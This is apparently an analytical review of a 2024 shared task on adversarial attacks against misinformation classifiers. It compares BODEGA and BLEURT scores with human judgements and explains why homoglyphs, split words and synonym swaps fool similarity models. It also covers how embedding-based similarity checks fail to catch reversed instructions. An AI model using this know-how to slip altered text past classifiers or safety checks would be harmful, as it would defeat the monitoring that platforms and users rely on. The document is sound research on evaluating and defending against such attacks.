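SINAI's place also depends on which classifier the organisers chose for the human evaluation. On the same fact-checking texts, SINAI succeeded 97% of the time against BERT and 98% against the BiLSTM, and it had the highest BODEGA score of any team in both cases, at 0.82. If the judges had accepted the same share of each team's texts for these two classifiers, the correlation between BODEGA scores and human verdicts would have been −0.03 for BERT and 0.14 for the BiLSTM, compared with −0.94 for RoBERTa. The BODEGA score would still have been a poor guide to meaning, but the human ranking would not have looked like a reversal of the automatic one.

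MMU_NLP's total was low because its semantic score averaged only 0.63 over the competition. Its success rate averaged 63%, well above SINAI's. In the judged pairing, people accepted 96% of MMU_NLP's texts, but their BLEURT score was 0.78, still below TextTrojaners' and OpenFact's.

MMU_NLP's semantic scores were lower for the two longer kinds of text. They were 0.55 to 0.62 for news (605 words on average) and 0.42 to 0.46 for rumours (253 words), but 0.74 to 0.78 for fact-checking (38 words) and propaganda (21 words). Roadhouse and colleagues, who report these lengths, suggest that a longer text needs more alterations before the classifier changes its decision, and that each alteration lowers the score.

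This is plausible, but length cannot be the only cause. The COVID-19 texts average only 27 words, and MMU_NLP's semantic scores for them were no higher than 0.60. The number of altered words probably matters more. SINAI used homoglyphs on the same news articles and scored 0.87 or 0.88 on semantic similarity because it stopped after altering one token. MMU_NLP kept altering words until the classifier misclassified the text or the program ran out of candidates. Its character scores for news stayed at 0.97 or above, so even these texts had few edits for their length. The semantic score must therefore have fallen mainly because of how BLEURT processes unfamiliar characters. Nobody asked people about the long texts, and a reader might also find an article with dozens of odd letters harder to follow.

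The semantic score failed most seriously when comparing different kinds of change. It ranked the three character-level teams in the same order as the judges did (SINAI, MMU_NLP, TurQUaz), though with only three teams this could be chance. But it ranked TextTrojaners and OpenFact, whose texts kept their meaning 7% and 11% of the time, above MMU_NLP at 96% and TurQUaz at 62%. The success rate doesn't explain this error, because the semantic score covers only successful attacks.

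### Why changed facts scored well

Lewoniewski and colleagues examined a sample of OpenFact's altered texts to find out why people had rejected so many. About half of the changes introduced false information, such as turning "Teck was a professional athlete" into "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter reversed a statement, as when "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack". Another 10% failed for other reasons, including stray French words and nonsense. Only about 15% fully preserved the meaning, which is close to the judges' figure of 11%.

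Lewoniewski and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between these results and their semantic scores. BLEURT may be less sensitive than people, and the scoring program averages BLEURT over the parts of a text, while a person judges the text as a whole. In fact-checking, the parts are the claim and the evidence. If an attack reverses the claim, and BLEURT scores the new claim 0.64 and the unchanged evidence 1, the average is 0.82, which is also OpenFact's semantic score in the judged pairing.

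They also defend their texts by arguing that the average text in the competition has six sentences, so changing one leaves most of the meaning intact. This may be fair for a news article, but it does not work for fact-checking, because the classifier has to decide whether one particular claim is true, and the evidence only helps it do so.

Some teams also used BLEURT to choose which texts to submit. TextTrojaners' program usually collected ten altered versions that fooled the classifier and kept the one with the highest BLEURT score. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that this filters out contradictory versions, but the judges' figure of 7% suggests that it mostly failed. Selecting on a score favours texts that the score overrates, so this alone probably made TextTrojaners' 0.84 too high. Palöri made less use of BLEURT, sorting candidates with it only for words missing from its synonym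 list.

The team acknowledges that its language model proposed words to fit the surrounding sentence, regardless of the word they would replace, so a replacement could have the opposite meaning. Removing a word could also leave the sentence meaningless. He and colleagues make a similar point about Palöri's texts, whose semantic score averaged 0.587 over the competition. BLEURT often gives a high score when a single word changes to a close synonym, while a person considers the whole context. They add that each replacement takes a text further from the original.

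Changed facts cause another problem in fact-checking, because they can make the classifier's new decision correct. In the paper that introduced BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues require an adversarial example to keep the same correct response as well as the same meaning. If the evidence shows that Grease had a soundtrack, the claim that it did not is false, but the altered claim is true. A classifier that switches from "refuted" to "supported" is then correct. BODEGA still counts this as a successful attack, since it only checks whether the decision changed. OpenFact's 100% success rate on fact-checking therefore includes many texts that may not have fooled the classifier.

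### Counting only the attacks that kept their meaning

Neither ranking measures how often an attack fooled the classifier while preserving the text's meaning. The BODEGA score relies on a poor estimate of meaning, and the human percentage excludes failed attacks. Multiplying the success rate by the share of successful texts that kept their meaning gives the valid success rate, the share of all attacked texts that met both requirements.

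*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) had already proposed a very similar figure, the "real" attack success rate, which estimates how many successful attacks would also convince a reader that the meaning was unchanged. For a perfect attack, the ordinary and real rates would both be high and nearly equal.

| Team | Success rate | Meaning preserved | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
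| MMU_NLP | 0.68 | 96% | 0.65 |
| TurQUaz | 1.00 | 62% | 0.62 |
| SINAI | 0.50 | 99% | 0.50 |
| Palöri | 1.00 | 14% | 0.14 |
| OpenFact | 1.00 | 11% | 0.11 |
| TextTrojaners | 1.00 | 7% | 0.07 |

The three character-level teams now lead by a wide margin, but SINAI is no longer first among them. TurQUaz (0.62) almost matches MMU_NLP (0.65) because it fooled the classifier every time. The difference between them means little, since TurQUaz's score is based on 100 texts and could be off by about ten percentage points either way. The valid success rate has a rank correlation of −0.66 with the official leaderboard, so counting failed attacks weakens the reversal but does not remove it.

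SINAI's figure is the least certain, because its reported success rates conflict. For fact-checking against RoBERTa, the official results give a success rate of 0.50 and a BODEGA score of 0.44, while Valle-Aguilera and colleagues report 0.92 and 0.77. Their success rates for the other four domains are within two percentage points of the official ones. A misprint is unlikely, because each fact-checking result is consistent with the semantic and character scores reported with it.

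The two figures probably come from different runs of the program. Both the team and the organisers report an overall average of 0.351 for SINAI, which fits only the lower fact-checking score. The query counts also suggest separate runs. For short texts, the team's method first alters one token at a time, and makes several changes together only if that fails. In the official results, SINAI used an average of 43 queries per fact-checking text against RoBERTa, compared with 251 against BERT and 507 against the BiLSTM. A fact-checking text has about 38 words, so a single pass through it would take roughly 43 queries. The submitted run may have stopped after that first pass.

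The higher fact-checking score would raise SINAI's average to about 0.373, still below MMU_NLP's 0.385, so the automatic ranking would not change. The order by valid success rate could change. If the judges had also accepted 99% of the texts from the more successful run, SINAI's rate would be 0.91, far ahead of everyone else's. But that run had a lower character score, 0.97 instead of 0.99, so its texts contained more changes and people might have accepted fewer of them.

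The same uncertainty affects what we can conclude from the 99% about homoglyphs in general. If the submitted run did stop after one pass, each of SINAI's judged texts had a single altered token, and that one change was enough to fool the classifier. The judges never saw the changes SINAI's method would have needed to make to fool it on the other half of the texts.

### Did the homoglyphs deceive the judges?

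Przybyła and colleagues take SINAI's 99% as a sign that homoglyphs "can successfully deceive the annotator's eye". Valle-Aguilera and colleagues likewise call their attack the stealthiest in the competition. The evaluation could not establish either claim, because it highlighted the differences between the two texts and asked annotators about meaning. An annotator who saw a digit 1 in place of the letter l in "launched" would still have marked the meaning as preserved.

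The choice of characters is another reason to doubt that invisibility decided the result. SINAI's program picked homoglyphs at random from a software library's list, without checking how closely each one matched the original letter. The TurQUaz team used only homoglyphs that it considered indistinguishable to the human eye, yet it finished 37 percentage points behind SINAI.

TurQUaz probably lost most of those points because it also split words. For each word it altered, the team's method randomly used either a homoglyph or a split, and people accepted at least 96% of the texts from the two homoglyph teams. Demirok and colleagues expected readers to understand split words easily, such as "nat ural language processing", but the judges often found that the team's texts made no sense. The comparison suggests that some character-level changes preserve meaning much better than others.

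SINAI's result also covers edits other than homoglyphs. Valle-Aguilera and colleagues report that many of their successful changes to short texts only deleted punctuation marks. Fact-checking texts are short, so some of the 100 judged examples probably had a missing comma or quotation mark and no homoglyph. Such a deletion rarely changes a claim's meaning, which would help explain why almost every text passed. MMU_NLP's 96% is better evidence on homoglyphs, since its submitted method did not delete anything.

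Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge in their overview that the evaluation did not directly assess how the altered texts looked. The 99% is therefore good evidence that people could still tell what the claims said, but it cannot show how many would have noticed anything odd if they had seen the altered text on its own.

### Beyond fact-checking

The organisers suggest that the rankings may have differed because the judges saw only fact-checking texts, where every word matters. Valle-Aguilera and colleagues write that their attack preserved 99% of the meaning "among all datasets", but the human evaluation covered only the fact-checking dataset.

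Evidence from other domains is mixed. Przybyła and colleagues had rarely found a significant change of meaning when they inspected BODEGA's highest-scoring news examples, so word-level attacks might have done much better with the judges if the organisers had chosen news. But Lewoniewski and colleagues found that only about 15% of OpenFact's individual changes preserved the meaning, and their sample seems to extend beyond fact-checking, since one example is the advice "Stay safe when you return to work". Readers of a long article might forgive a sentence even though it is false.

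In a later study, *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, two of the shared task's organisers and a colleague conclude from the task that replacing single words often changes the meaning of a whole phrase and makes the altered text unusable (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024). They therefore built an attack that uses a large language model to rephrase part of a text and then applies the individual changes step by step.

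They also designed a new human evaluation, this time covering all four of BODEGA's original domains. Two linguists compared pairs of altered texts made from the same original, one by the new method and one by the best rival method. They chose the version that better preserved the meaning and, separately, the one that read more naturally. They could also answer "both" or "neither", although the instructions encouraged them to choose even when the difference was small.

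This design adds a question about how natural the text seems, which the shared task left out. It is less suited to calculating a valid success rate, because the better of two altered texts may still differ in meaning from the original. Przybyła and colleagues also used BODEGA scores to choose the language model and instructions for their attack, so the linguists only saw texts from the version that had scored best on the benchmark.

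## Why do similarity models misjudge altered text?

Similarity models make two opposite errors on adversarial text. They give low scores to text that people can still read, because a changed letter breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. They also give high scores to text whose meaning has changed, because most of the wording is the same and the new words tend to appear in the same kinds of sentence as the old ones. In the 2024 shared task, OpenFact's texts, which contained changed facts, got a higher semantic score than MMU_NLP's homoglyph texts, nearly all of which kept their meaning.

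### From one letter to a lower score

Suppose an attacker replaces the Latin a in "The claim is true" with a Cyrillic а. BERT's tokeniser, WordPiece, has "the", "is" and "true" in its list, but not the altered "claim", so it splits that word into fragments. It takes the longest fragment in the list that matches the beginning of the word, then does the same with the rest. *Layer or Representation Space* (Vu, Moosavi and Eger, 2022) gives the example of "bassing", which splits into "bass" and "ing". The altered "claim" might split into "cl", "а" and "im". If the list had no fragment for the Cyrillic letter, the tokeniser would replace the whole word with the marker for "unknown".

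The model then looks up an embedding for each token. The token "claim" appeared in many training sentences about claims, so its embedding reflects the word's meaning. The fragments "cl" and "im" occur in many unrelated words, and the Cyrillic letter occurs mostly in other languages, so their embeddings reflect little of that meaning. As the model processes the sentence, it adjusts each embedding to fit the surrounding tokens. This may recover some of the lost meaning from context, but it also shifts the embeddings of the intact words nearby.

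A small calculation shows what this does to BERTScore. The earlier example, "The claim is not true", had an F1 of 0.97, assuming that "not" had a best cosine of 0.7 and every other token had 1. Now suppose that each of the three fragments has a best cosine of 0.7, and so does the original word "claim", which has lost its match. Then:

- P = (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.7) / 6 = 0.85
- R = (3 × 1 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.925
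- F1 = 0.89

The look-alike letter lowers the score more than the negation does, even though the letter doesn't change the claim. The broken word adds three poor matches to precision and one to recall, while "not" adds only one poor match to precision.

Extra tokens are only part of the problem. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares 110 pairs of prompts that differ by one typo, using a small language model with GPT-2's tokeniser. The typos increased the number of tokens by only 8% on average, but the internal states from which the model predicts the word after the prompt had an average cosine similarity of just 0.857 between the correct and misspelled versions. This model was not a similarity metric, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how far one typo can move an embedding.

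A changed letter affects some tokenisers more than others. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenisers which keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos and similar noise. Tokenisers that always use small fragments split an altered word into much the same pieces as the original.

BERTScore uses the tokeniser of its underlying language model. BLEURT-20 is based on RemBERT, a multilingual model whose list of word fragments covers more than 100 languages. That list includes Cyrillic letters, so a Cyrillic а in an English word is more likely to split the word into fragments than to make it unknown. The original Universal Sentence Encoder converts text to lower case and splits it into whole words and punctuation marks, so its word list may not contain a misspelled word.

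Some tokenisers also clean the text first, which cancels certain changes. The "uncased" version of BERT, which Vu and colleagues used, converts capitals to lower case, strips accents and deletes invisible formatting characters. "CLAIM", "cláim" and a "claim" with a hidden non-joiner all reach the model as "claim". With this version, BERTScore would not be affected by a string of non-joiners that sharply lowers the character score in BODEGA. But neither these steps nor Unicode's standard normalisation turns a Cyrillic а into a Latin one, or the digit 1 into the letter l. Unicode normalisation merges variants such as full-width letters, but keeps look-alikes from different scripts separate.

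### When noise makes the best metric the worst

Vu and colleagues tested how well BERTScore agrees with human ratings when a text contains many altered characters. They used data from a 2019 machine translation competition, in which people rated English translations from seven languages. BERTScore rates a translation by comparing it with a reference, a correct translation of the same sentence. They garbled the references in five ways taken from Eger and Benz: stray symbols, missing vowels, keyboard slips, respelling by sound and look-alike characters. In the heaviest condition, each letter had a 30% chance of being changed. Dropping vowels at that rate turned "Now they have come to an agreement" into "Nw thy have come to an grmnt".

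They measured agreement with a version of Kendall's correlation. If C is the number of pairs of translations that the metric puts in the same order as people did, and D is the number that it puts in the opposite order, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

The table shows averages over the seven languages for four models that can supply BERTScore's embeddings. A value of 0 means the metric does no better than chance. ByT5 is the model that processes text as bytes. The noisy references contain look-alike characters at the 30% rate.

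| Model inside BERTScore | Clean references | Noisy references | Noisy references, first layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.318 | 0.033 | 0.174 |
| ByT5-small | 0.290 | 0.264 | 0.264 |
| ByT5-base | 0.319 | 0.061 | 0.264 |
| ByT5-large | 0.319 | 0.036 | 0.262 |

BERT-base ordered about 66% of the pairs as people did when the references were clean and about 52% when they were noisy. With noisy references, its correlation was slightly negative for four of the seven languages. BERT-large had the best correlation on clean text, at 0.325, but that correlation also dropped considerably as the noise increased. ByT5-small had the lowest correlation on clean text and the highest on noisy text. The other four noise conditions followed the same pattern.

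The two larger ByT5 models did almost as badly as BERT-base, so processing bytes is not enough by itself. The choice of layer, shown in the last column, may explain why. A language model passes its embeddings through a series of layers, and BERTScore uses the layer whose scores agreed best with human judgements on an older, clean dataset. This is the first layer for ByT5-small but the thirtieth for ByT5-large. When Vu and colleagues used the first layer of every model instead, all three ByT5 models stayed above 0.26 on noisy text. They suggest that noise builds up from layer to layer. BERT-base also improved, but only to 0.174, which suggests that its tokeniser does some of the damage before the first layer.

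The noise in this experiment was much heavier than in many attacks. If each letter has a 30% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 17% chance of staying intact (0.7⁵). SINAI's program altered at most one token per news article. People had also rated the translations without seeing the garbled references. The results therefore show that BERTScore stopped tracking translation quality, but they do not show how easily a reader could have understood the garbled text.

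Vu and colleagues also tested unaltered text, using translations between Hindi and Bengali and between Zulu and Xhosa, languages in which multilingual BERT splits many ordinary words. ByT5-small agreed with people better than multilingual BERT did in all four directions. From Xhosa to Zulu, for example, its correlation was 0.311, compared with 0.266 for multilingual BERT. The gaps are much smaller than with heavy noise, but in this test the metric and the human judges rated the same text.

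### Twelve edits of typos, fifty-three of synonyms

In a test on news articles by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the Universal Sentence Encoder gave TextFooler's synonyms higher similarity scores than DeepWordBug's typos, even though TextFooler made far more edits. The table adds other programs from the same test, including the team's own, Charmer, and a faster version of it.

| Program | What it changes | Success rate | Edits per text | Similarity |
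|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | Characters | 99% | 3.68 | 0.95 |
| Charmer-Fast | Characters | 96% | 4.85 | 0.92 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 61% | 11.75 | 0.78 |
| BAE-R | Words | 17% | 15.07 | 0.97 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Words | 30% | 20.66 | 0.93 |
| TextFooler | Words | 79% | 53.18 | 0.84 |

Each edit by the three character-level programs lowered the similarity score by 0.014 to 0.019, compared with only 0.002 or 0.003 for the word-level programs. But character-level text does not always score badly. Charmer kept a similarity of 0.95 because it needed fewer than four edits per text.

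Part of the gap arises because edits are counted by character. Replacing a six-letter word with an unrelated one can take six edits but affect only one word, whereas six typos can alter six words. The programs also succeeded on different texts, and BAE-R's 0.97 covers only the 17% of articles on which its attack worked. Above all, the comparison is between a similarity score and an edit count, with no human readers, so it can't show whether people would have found the typos or the synonyms closer to the original.

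### Why opposites get similar embeddings

Similarity models give high scores to text whose meaning has changed partly because they learn what words mean from the words around them, and opposites often appear in the same contexts. People write "the hotel was cheap" and "the hotel was pricey" in otherwise similar reviews, so the two adjectives get similar embeddings. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, use this pair of words to explain why ordinary word embeddings often fail to separate synonyms from antonyms.

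Xu and colleagues also tested a partial solution, counter-fitted embeddings, which other researchers had made by using dictionaries to move words with opposite meanings further apart. They trained a program to rewrite reviews so that a classifier misjudged the writer's opinion, and had two annotators check a small sample. The share of rewritten reviews that still expressed the original opinion rose from 46% with ordinary embeddings to 64% with counter-fitted ones. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, did not reflect this improvement, scoring 80.3 out of 100 with ordinary embeddings and 79.9 with counter-fitted ones.

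Names and years have the same problem as adjectives. "Harvard" and "Oxford" both appear in sentences about studies and professors, and 1990 and 1991 appear in sentences about much the same events, but whether swapping them changes the meaning can be a matter of opinion. *When Claims Evolve* (2025), which tests embedding models on edited misinformation, counts changing "a Harvard study" to "an Oxford study" as keeping the meaning, though a judge of fact-checking texts could reasonably disagree.

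Similarity models also misjudge altered text because a small change has little effect on the embedding of a long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the sentence encoder SONAR and a long sentence announcing that funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so the negated pair scored higher than the pair that agreed in meaning.

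### How far shared wording explains the scores

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, argues that cosine similarity mostly measures how much wording two texts share. He audited a software check meant to block rewritten instructions whose meaning had drifted from the original. The check blocked any rewrite with a cosine below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it blocked none of them because all scored at least 0.83. One changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.96.

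A stricter cut-off would not have solved the problem, because 15 rewrites that kept the meaning scored between 0.87 and 0.99, almost the same range as those that changed it. The scores were even less useful for catching changed quantities, or a "must" that had become a "should", than for catching negation.

People can usually reverse an instruction by changing one word, while restating it changes nearly every word. In Frias's texts, reversals shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original, and full restatements shared about 6%. A similarity score based on wording will therefore rate the reversal as closer to the original than the restatement is.

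To separate wording from meaning, Frias built pairs in which the reversal and the faithful version shared the same number of words with the original. The two best encoders scored the faithful version higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The encoder used in the audited software stayed close to chance. So a good encoder does detect a reversal, but differences in wording can easily outweigh it. The test was small, with ten pairs per condition and one annotator, but it is directly relevant to adversarial text because word-level attackers usually replace as few words as they can. Their texts therefore share most of their words with the originals even when a fact has changed.

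*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found the same influence of wording. It tested 29 embedding models on more than 13,000 sets of three sentences: an original, a true paraphrase and a version with similar wording but a different meaning. In one set, "you need to get somebody like Warren to do it" became "you don't need to". Two people checked 200 of the changed versions and agreed that the meaning differed in nearly all of them. The table shows how often a model rated the changed version at least as close to the original as the paraphrase.

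| Change of meaning | Changed version scored at least as high |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with its opposite | 31% |
| Adding or removing a negation | 29% |
| Swapping who did what to whom | 21% |
| Leaving out a detail | 10% |
| Using a more general word | 9% |

The errors depended heavily on how the paraphrases were worded. LaBSE scored 0.97 out of 1, the highest of the 29 models, on a dataset where the originals and paraphrases shared most of their words. Its score fell to 0.54 on the other dataset, where the paraphrases used much more varied wording. The best model overall, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 to 0.80. A test with closely worded paraphrases can therefore make a model look much more sensitive to meaning than it is.

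### Numbers, scrambled text and newer models

Newer and larger models still have these problems. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, for "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other gave her 5%. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Models based on large language models did slightly better, at 56%. With four-digit whole numbers, accuracy was no better than guessing.

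This suggests that a check might miss a change from 1990 to 1991, but it doesn't prove it. Deng and colleagues left out dates, and their task was harder in one respect, because a model had to work out that 20 is more than 15, whereas a check on altered text only has to detect that a number is different.

Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, tested five commercial models from OpenAI, Google, Cohere and Voyage for both kinds of error together. They made superficial changes to long documents, such as deleting every tenth character, capitalising letters at random and writing 3 for e or 0 for o. They also destroyed the meaning by shuffling words or sentences. A good measure should score the superficially changed document as closest to the original, a summary as less close and the shuffled version as least close.

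No measure reliably passed the test by Goel and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best embedding model, Google's gemini-embedding-001, scored 0.319, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small scored 0.011. A simple measure based on edit distance scored highest, at 0.333, but its lead is too small to mean much. Goel and colleagues also give two different definitions of the score, so the exact values are hard to interpret. The test is severe, since a model could fail by marking down the typos, rating the shuffled text too highly or giving the summary a low score. The test included digits in place of letters but no homoglyphs from other scripts.

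Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, compared a recent embedding model with human ratings. A language model rewrote English texts in several ways, such as paraphrasing, summarising or changing the style. Three people rated each of 800 rewrites from 1 to 5 for how well it made the intended change while preserving the meaning. Frank and Afli then measured how far each rewrite moved the text's embedding.

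Rewrites that people rated lower tended to move further in embedding space, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between distance moved and human rating was only about −0.20 for most kinds of rewriting. It was strongest, at −0.47, for texts translated into another language and back, and close to zero for texts that had been both expanded and summarised. One reason may be that people liked most of the rewrites, with an average rating of 4.09, so the ratings varied little. The rewrites were also not designed to fool a model. An attack program searches for versions that get past its checks, which gives it more chances to find texts that a similarity model overrates.

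### What people thought of synonym swaps

Morris and colleagues showed in 2020 how far people and automatic checks could differ on texts from the synonym-swapping programs TextFooler and GeneticAttack. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of program and dataset, all of them reviews, and had ten online workers judge each one. The workers saw both versions with the differences highlighted and rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

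Morris and colleagues had proposed an average of 4, or "agree", as the minimum for a valid example. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler ruined the meaning with a single swap, changing "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". However, the workers often disagreed with each other. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

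Human ratings can have the same bias as the embedding, depending on how researchers word the question. Morris and colleagues warn that if asked how "similar" two texts are, people tend to give high ratings to texts that share many words, even when the meanings differ.

LanguageTool also found 39% more grammar errors in the altered texts than in the originals, including many that people rarely make. "A" or "an" before a plural noun, as in "a grates, lanky flick", occurred 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts.

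To test whether the altered text raised suspicion, Morris and colleagues showed workers a shuffled mix of original film-review sentences and TextFooler's versions, and asked whether each was real or computer-altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They mistook 43% of the altered sentences for real ones, despite the low ratings for meaning, and 19% of the originals for altered ones.

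Morris and colleagues then set stricter limits using human ratings of word pairs and of texts produced at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99. On average, people agreed that the meaning was preserved when the cosine similarity was at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole texts. These limits, together with a grammar check, caused the fall in TextFooler's success rate described earlier. The table shows this fall for each dataset, along with the ratings for meaning.

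| Dataset | Meaning rating, old limits | Meaning rating, new limits | Success rate, old limits | Success rate, new limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The altered texts also became harder to spot. In a repeat of the suspicion test, workers were right 58.8% of the time. Most of the fall in the success rate came from the limit on swapped words. Without that limit, the success rate on film-review sentences would have been 52.9% instead of 10.6%. Removing only the sentence limit would have raised the rate to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check would have raised it to 11.6%.

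The experiment shows that embeddings can help screen synonyms if people set the limits, although most attacks then fail. But those limits may not suit typos. The Universal Sentence Encoder gave even Charmer's lightly edited texts an average similarity score of only 0.95. Morris and colleagues used a different encoder, but if it reacts similarly to typos, a minimum of 0.98 would reject many texts that people can read easily.

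### A case where scores and people agreed

Xu and colleagues found that automatic scores and human judgement gave the same ranking of three attack methods. The methods were TextFooler, the older HotFlip and the team's own rewriting program. All three altered Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens to fool a classifier that labelled reviews as positive or negative. They adjusted the methods to have roughly equal success rates so that differences in success would not affect the comparison of quality.

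Xu and colleagues compared their own program with TextFooler and HotFlip at two levels. At one level, the Universal Sentence Encoder scores were 0.84 for TextFooler, 0.75 for their program and 0.38 for HotFlip. Online workers then judged 50 successful examples from each method at each level. They also found TextFooler's versions the best paraphrases and the most natural, and HotFlip's the worst. The team concluded that the automatic scores had properly captured similarity of meaning and readability.

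Scoring was much easier under these conditions than in the 2024 shared task. All three methods changed words, so the encoder's scores for look-alike letters and false facts were never compared. The methods also differed very widely in quality, since HotFlip made replacements such as "ginko" for "hard", which makes no sense in a review. Reviews often express an opinion more than once, so a bad swap may do less harm than in a factual claim, where one changed word can make the whole text false. With only three methods, two unrelated rankings would match one time in six.

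The encoder's scores also did not match the workers' answers on one question. The encoder rated TextFooler's texts as closer in meaning to the originals, but when workers labelled each altered review as positive or negative, the team's own program preserved the original opinion best.

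## Why do readers overlook altered characters, or read through them?

Readers may overlook or read through an altered character for three reasons. The altered text may look exactly like the original, as it does when a font draws Latin a and Cyrillic а with the same shape. The reader may miss a small difference, such as a dot above a letter. Or the reader may see the difference and recognise the word anyway, as most people do with "he110".

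Readers miss or read through these changes for different reasons, though people call them all "unnoticed". If the substituted letter looks identical on the screen, readers can't see the difference however carefully they look, so the psychology of reading isn't needed to explain why they miss it. It can help explain why people miss a dot or read "he110" as "hello". The 99% of SINAI's texts that judges accepted in the 2024 shared task may include all three kinds of change.

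### Identical and nearly identical letters

In a survey about fake web addresses, people's ability to recognise a fake depended heavily on whether the alteration was visible. In *Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition*, Thao, Sawaya and colleagues (2019) asked 2,067 internet users in Japan whether each of 18 domain names was safe, and why. Eleven of the names imitated a well-known brand. The researchers counted an imitation as recognised only if the person gave a valid reason, such as the missing g in "goole.co.jp". The table shows six of the imitations.

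| Imitation | Called unsafe | Gave a valid reason |
|---|---|---|
| amazon.com, identical in appearance | 31.7% | 0% |
| paypal.com, identical in appearance | 63.4% | 0% |
| booking.com, with a nearly identical g | 63.5% | 0.2% |
| goole.co.jp | 68.6% | 8.1% |
| paypâl.com | 91.7% | 17.1% |
| faeceb0ok.com | 88.9% | 22.8% |

Many people who called an imitation unsafe were guessing. They also called the brands' less familiar but genuine addresses unsafe, and 94% did so for vi-vn.facebook.com. But the share who gave a valid reason probably underestimates how many people noticed the alteration, because some sense that a word looks wrong without being able to say why. The accent in "paypâl" raised the share of "unsafe" answers by 28 percentage points over the identical version, although only 17% of people gave a valid reason.

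How closely a look-alike character resembles the original also depends on which list it comes from. In *ShamFinder* (2019), a project on detecting fake domain names, people found the look-alikes in the project's own list more confusing than those in Unicode's list.

### From letters to words

Skilled readers take in several letters at once, rather than checking each in turn, and work out the word from partly approximate evidence. Marcet, Ros-García and colleagues (2026) report in *Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable?* that most computer models of reading divide this work into steps. In these models, the reader's visual system picks up lines and curves, matches them to abstract letters that are the same in capitals and lower case, and then works out the order of the letters with some tolerance for error.

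Brain recordings that Marcet and colleagues cite suggest that, between about 60 and 200 milliseconds after a word appears, brain activity mainly reflects where each letter falls in the field of view. From about 220 milliseconds, it increasingly reflects each letter's place in the word.

Readers need less evidence to recognise a word when the context helps them predict it. After "The boy could not solve the", few words fit as well as "problem", so a reader may accept a rough match. The eyes also move in jumps and skip some words, especially short or predictable ones. Readers see a skipped word only outside the sharp centre of their vision, where a small mark on a letter is hard to make out. *Nomen est omen*, an eye-movement study, treats skipping as part of normal reading and predicts that jumbled text will slow people down because they can no longer skip words.

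Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much jumbled letters hinder reading. They tracked the eyes of 30 students reading 80 sentences with letters swapped in about 40% of the words.

| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute | Pauses per sentence | Average pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | solve the problem | 255 | 10.4 | 236 ms |
| Inside the word | slove the probelm | 227 | 11.4 | 244 ms |
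| At the end | sloev the problme | 189 | 12.6 | 246 ms |
| At the beginning | oslve the rpoblem | 163 | 13.0 | 259 ms |

Swapping letters inside words slowed reading by 11%, at the end by 26% and at the beginning by 36%. The students still answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, although half reported a few words they had not understood. *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* cites another sentence-reading study in which swaps at the beginning of words also disrupted reading the most.

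The order of a word's inner letters affects how easily people can read it, despite a popular email claiming that any order will do if the first and last letters stay in place. A web page from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a research institute in Cambridge, offers "Arcdocnig to rrceaesh" as a counterexample. Both long words keep their first and last letters, but they are much harder to read than "probelm", where only two neighbouring letters are swapped.

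The importance of word beginnings may also explain why judges in the shared task often rejected split words. A space inside "natural" creates a false ending after "nat" and a false beginning at "ural". If readers work out letter order from the edges of a word, as in some of the models, the extra space gives them the wrong starting point. This is an inference, since Rayner and colleagues did not test split words.

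Replacing letters disrupts reading more than swapping them. Rayner and colleagues summarise a 1975 experiment that replaced letters with either similar-looking or different-looking ones. Similar-looking letters doubled reading time when they appeared inside a word ("pncblem") and raised it to 2.5 times normal at the beginning ("qroblem"). Different-looking letters tripled reading time inside a word ("prkylem") and quadrupled it at the beginning ("fyoblem"). Comprehension fell in every condition except when similar-looking letters appeared inside the word.

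That exception is encouraging for homoglyph attacks, because it suggests readers can still understand the text even when they have to slow down. The look-alikes in the experiment were also quite crude, with n standing for r and c for o. A closer homoglyph should slow readers less, and an identical one should not slow them at all.

### What a twentieth of a second reveals

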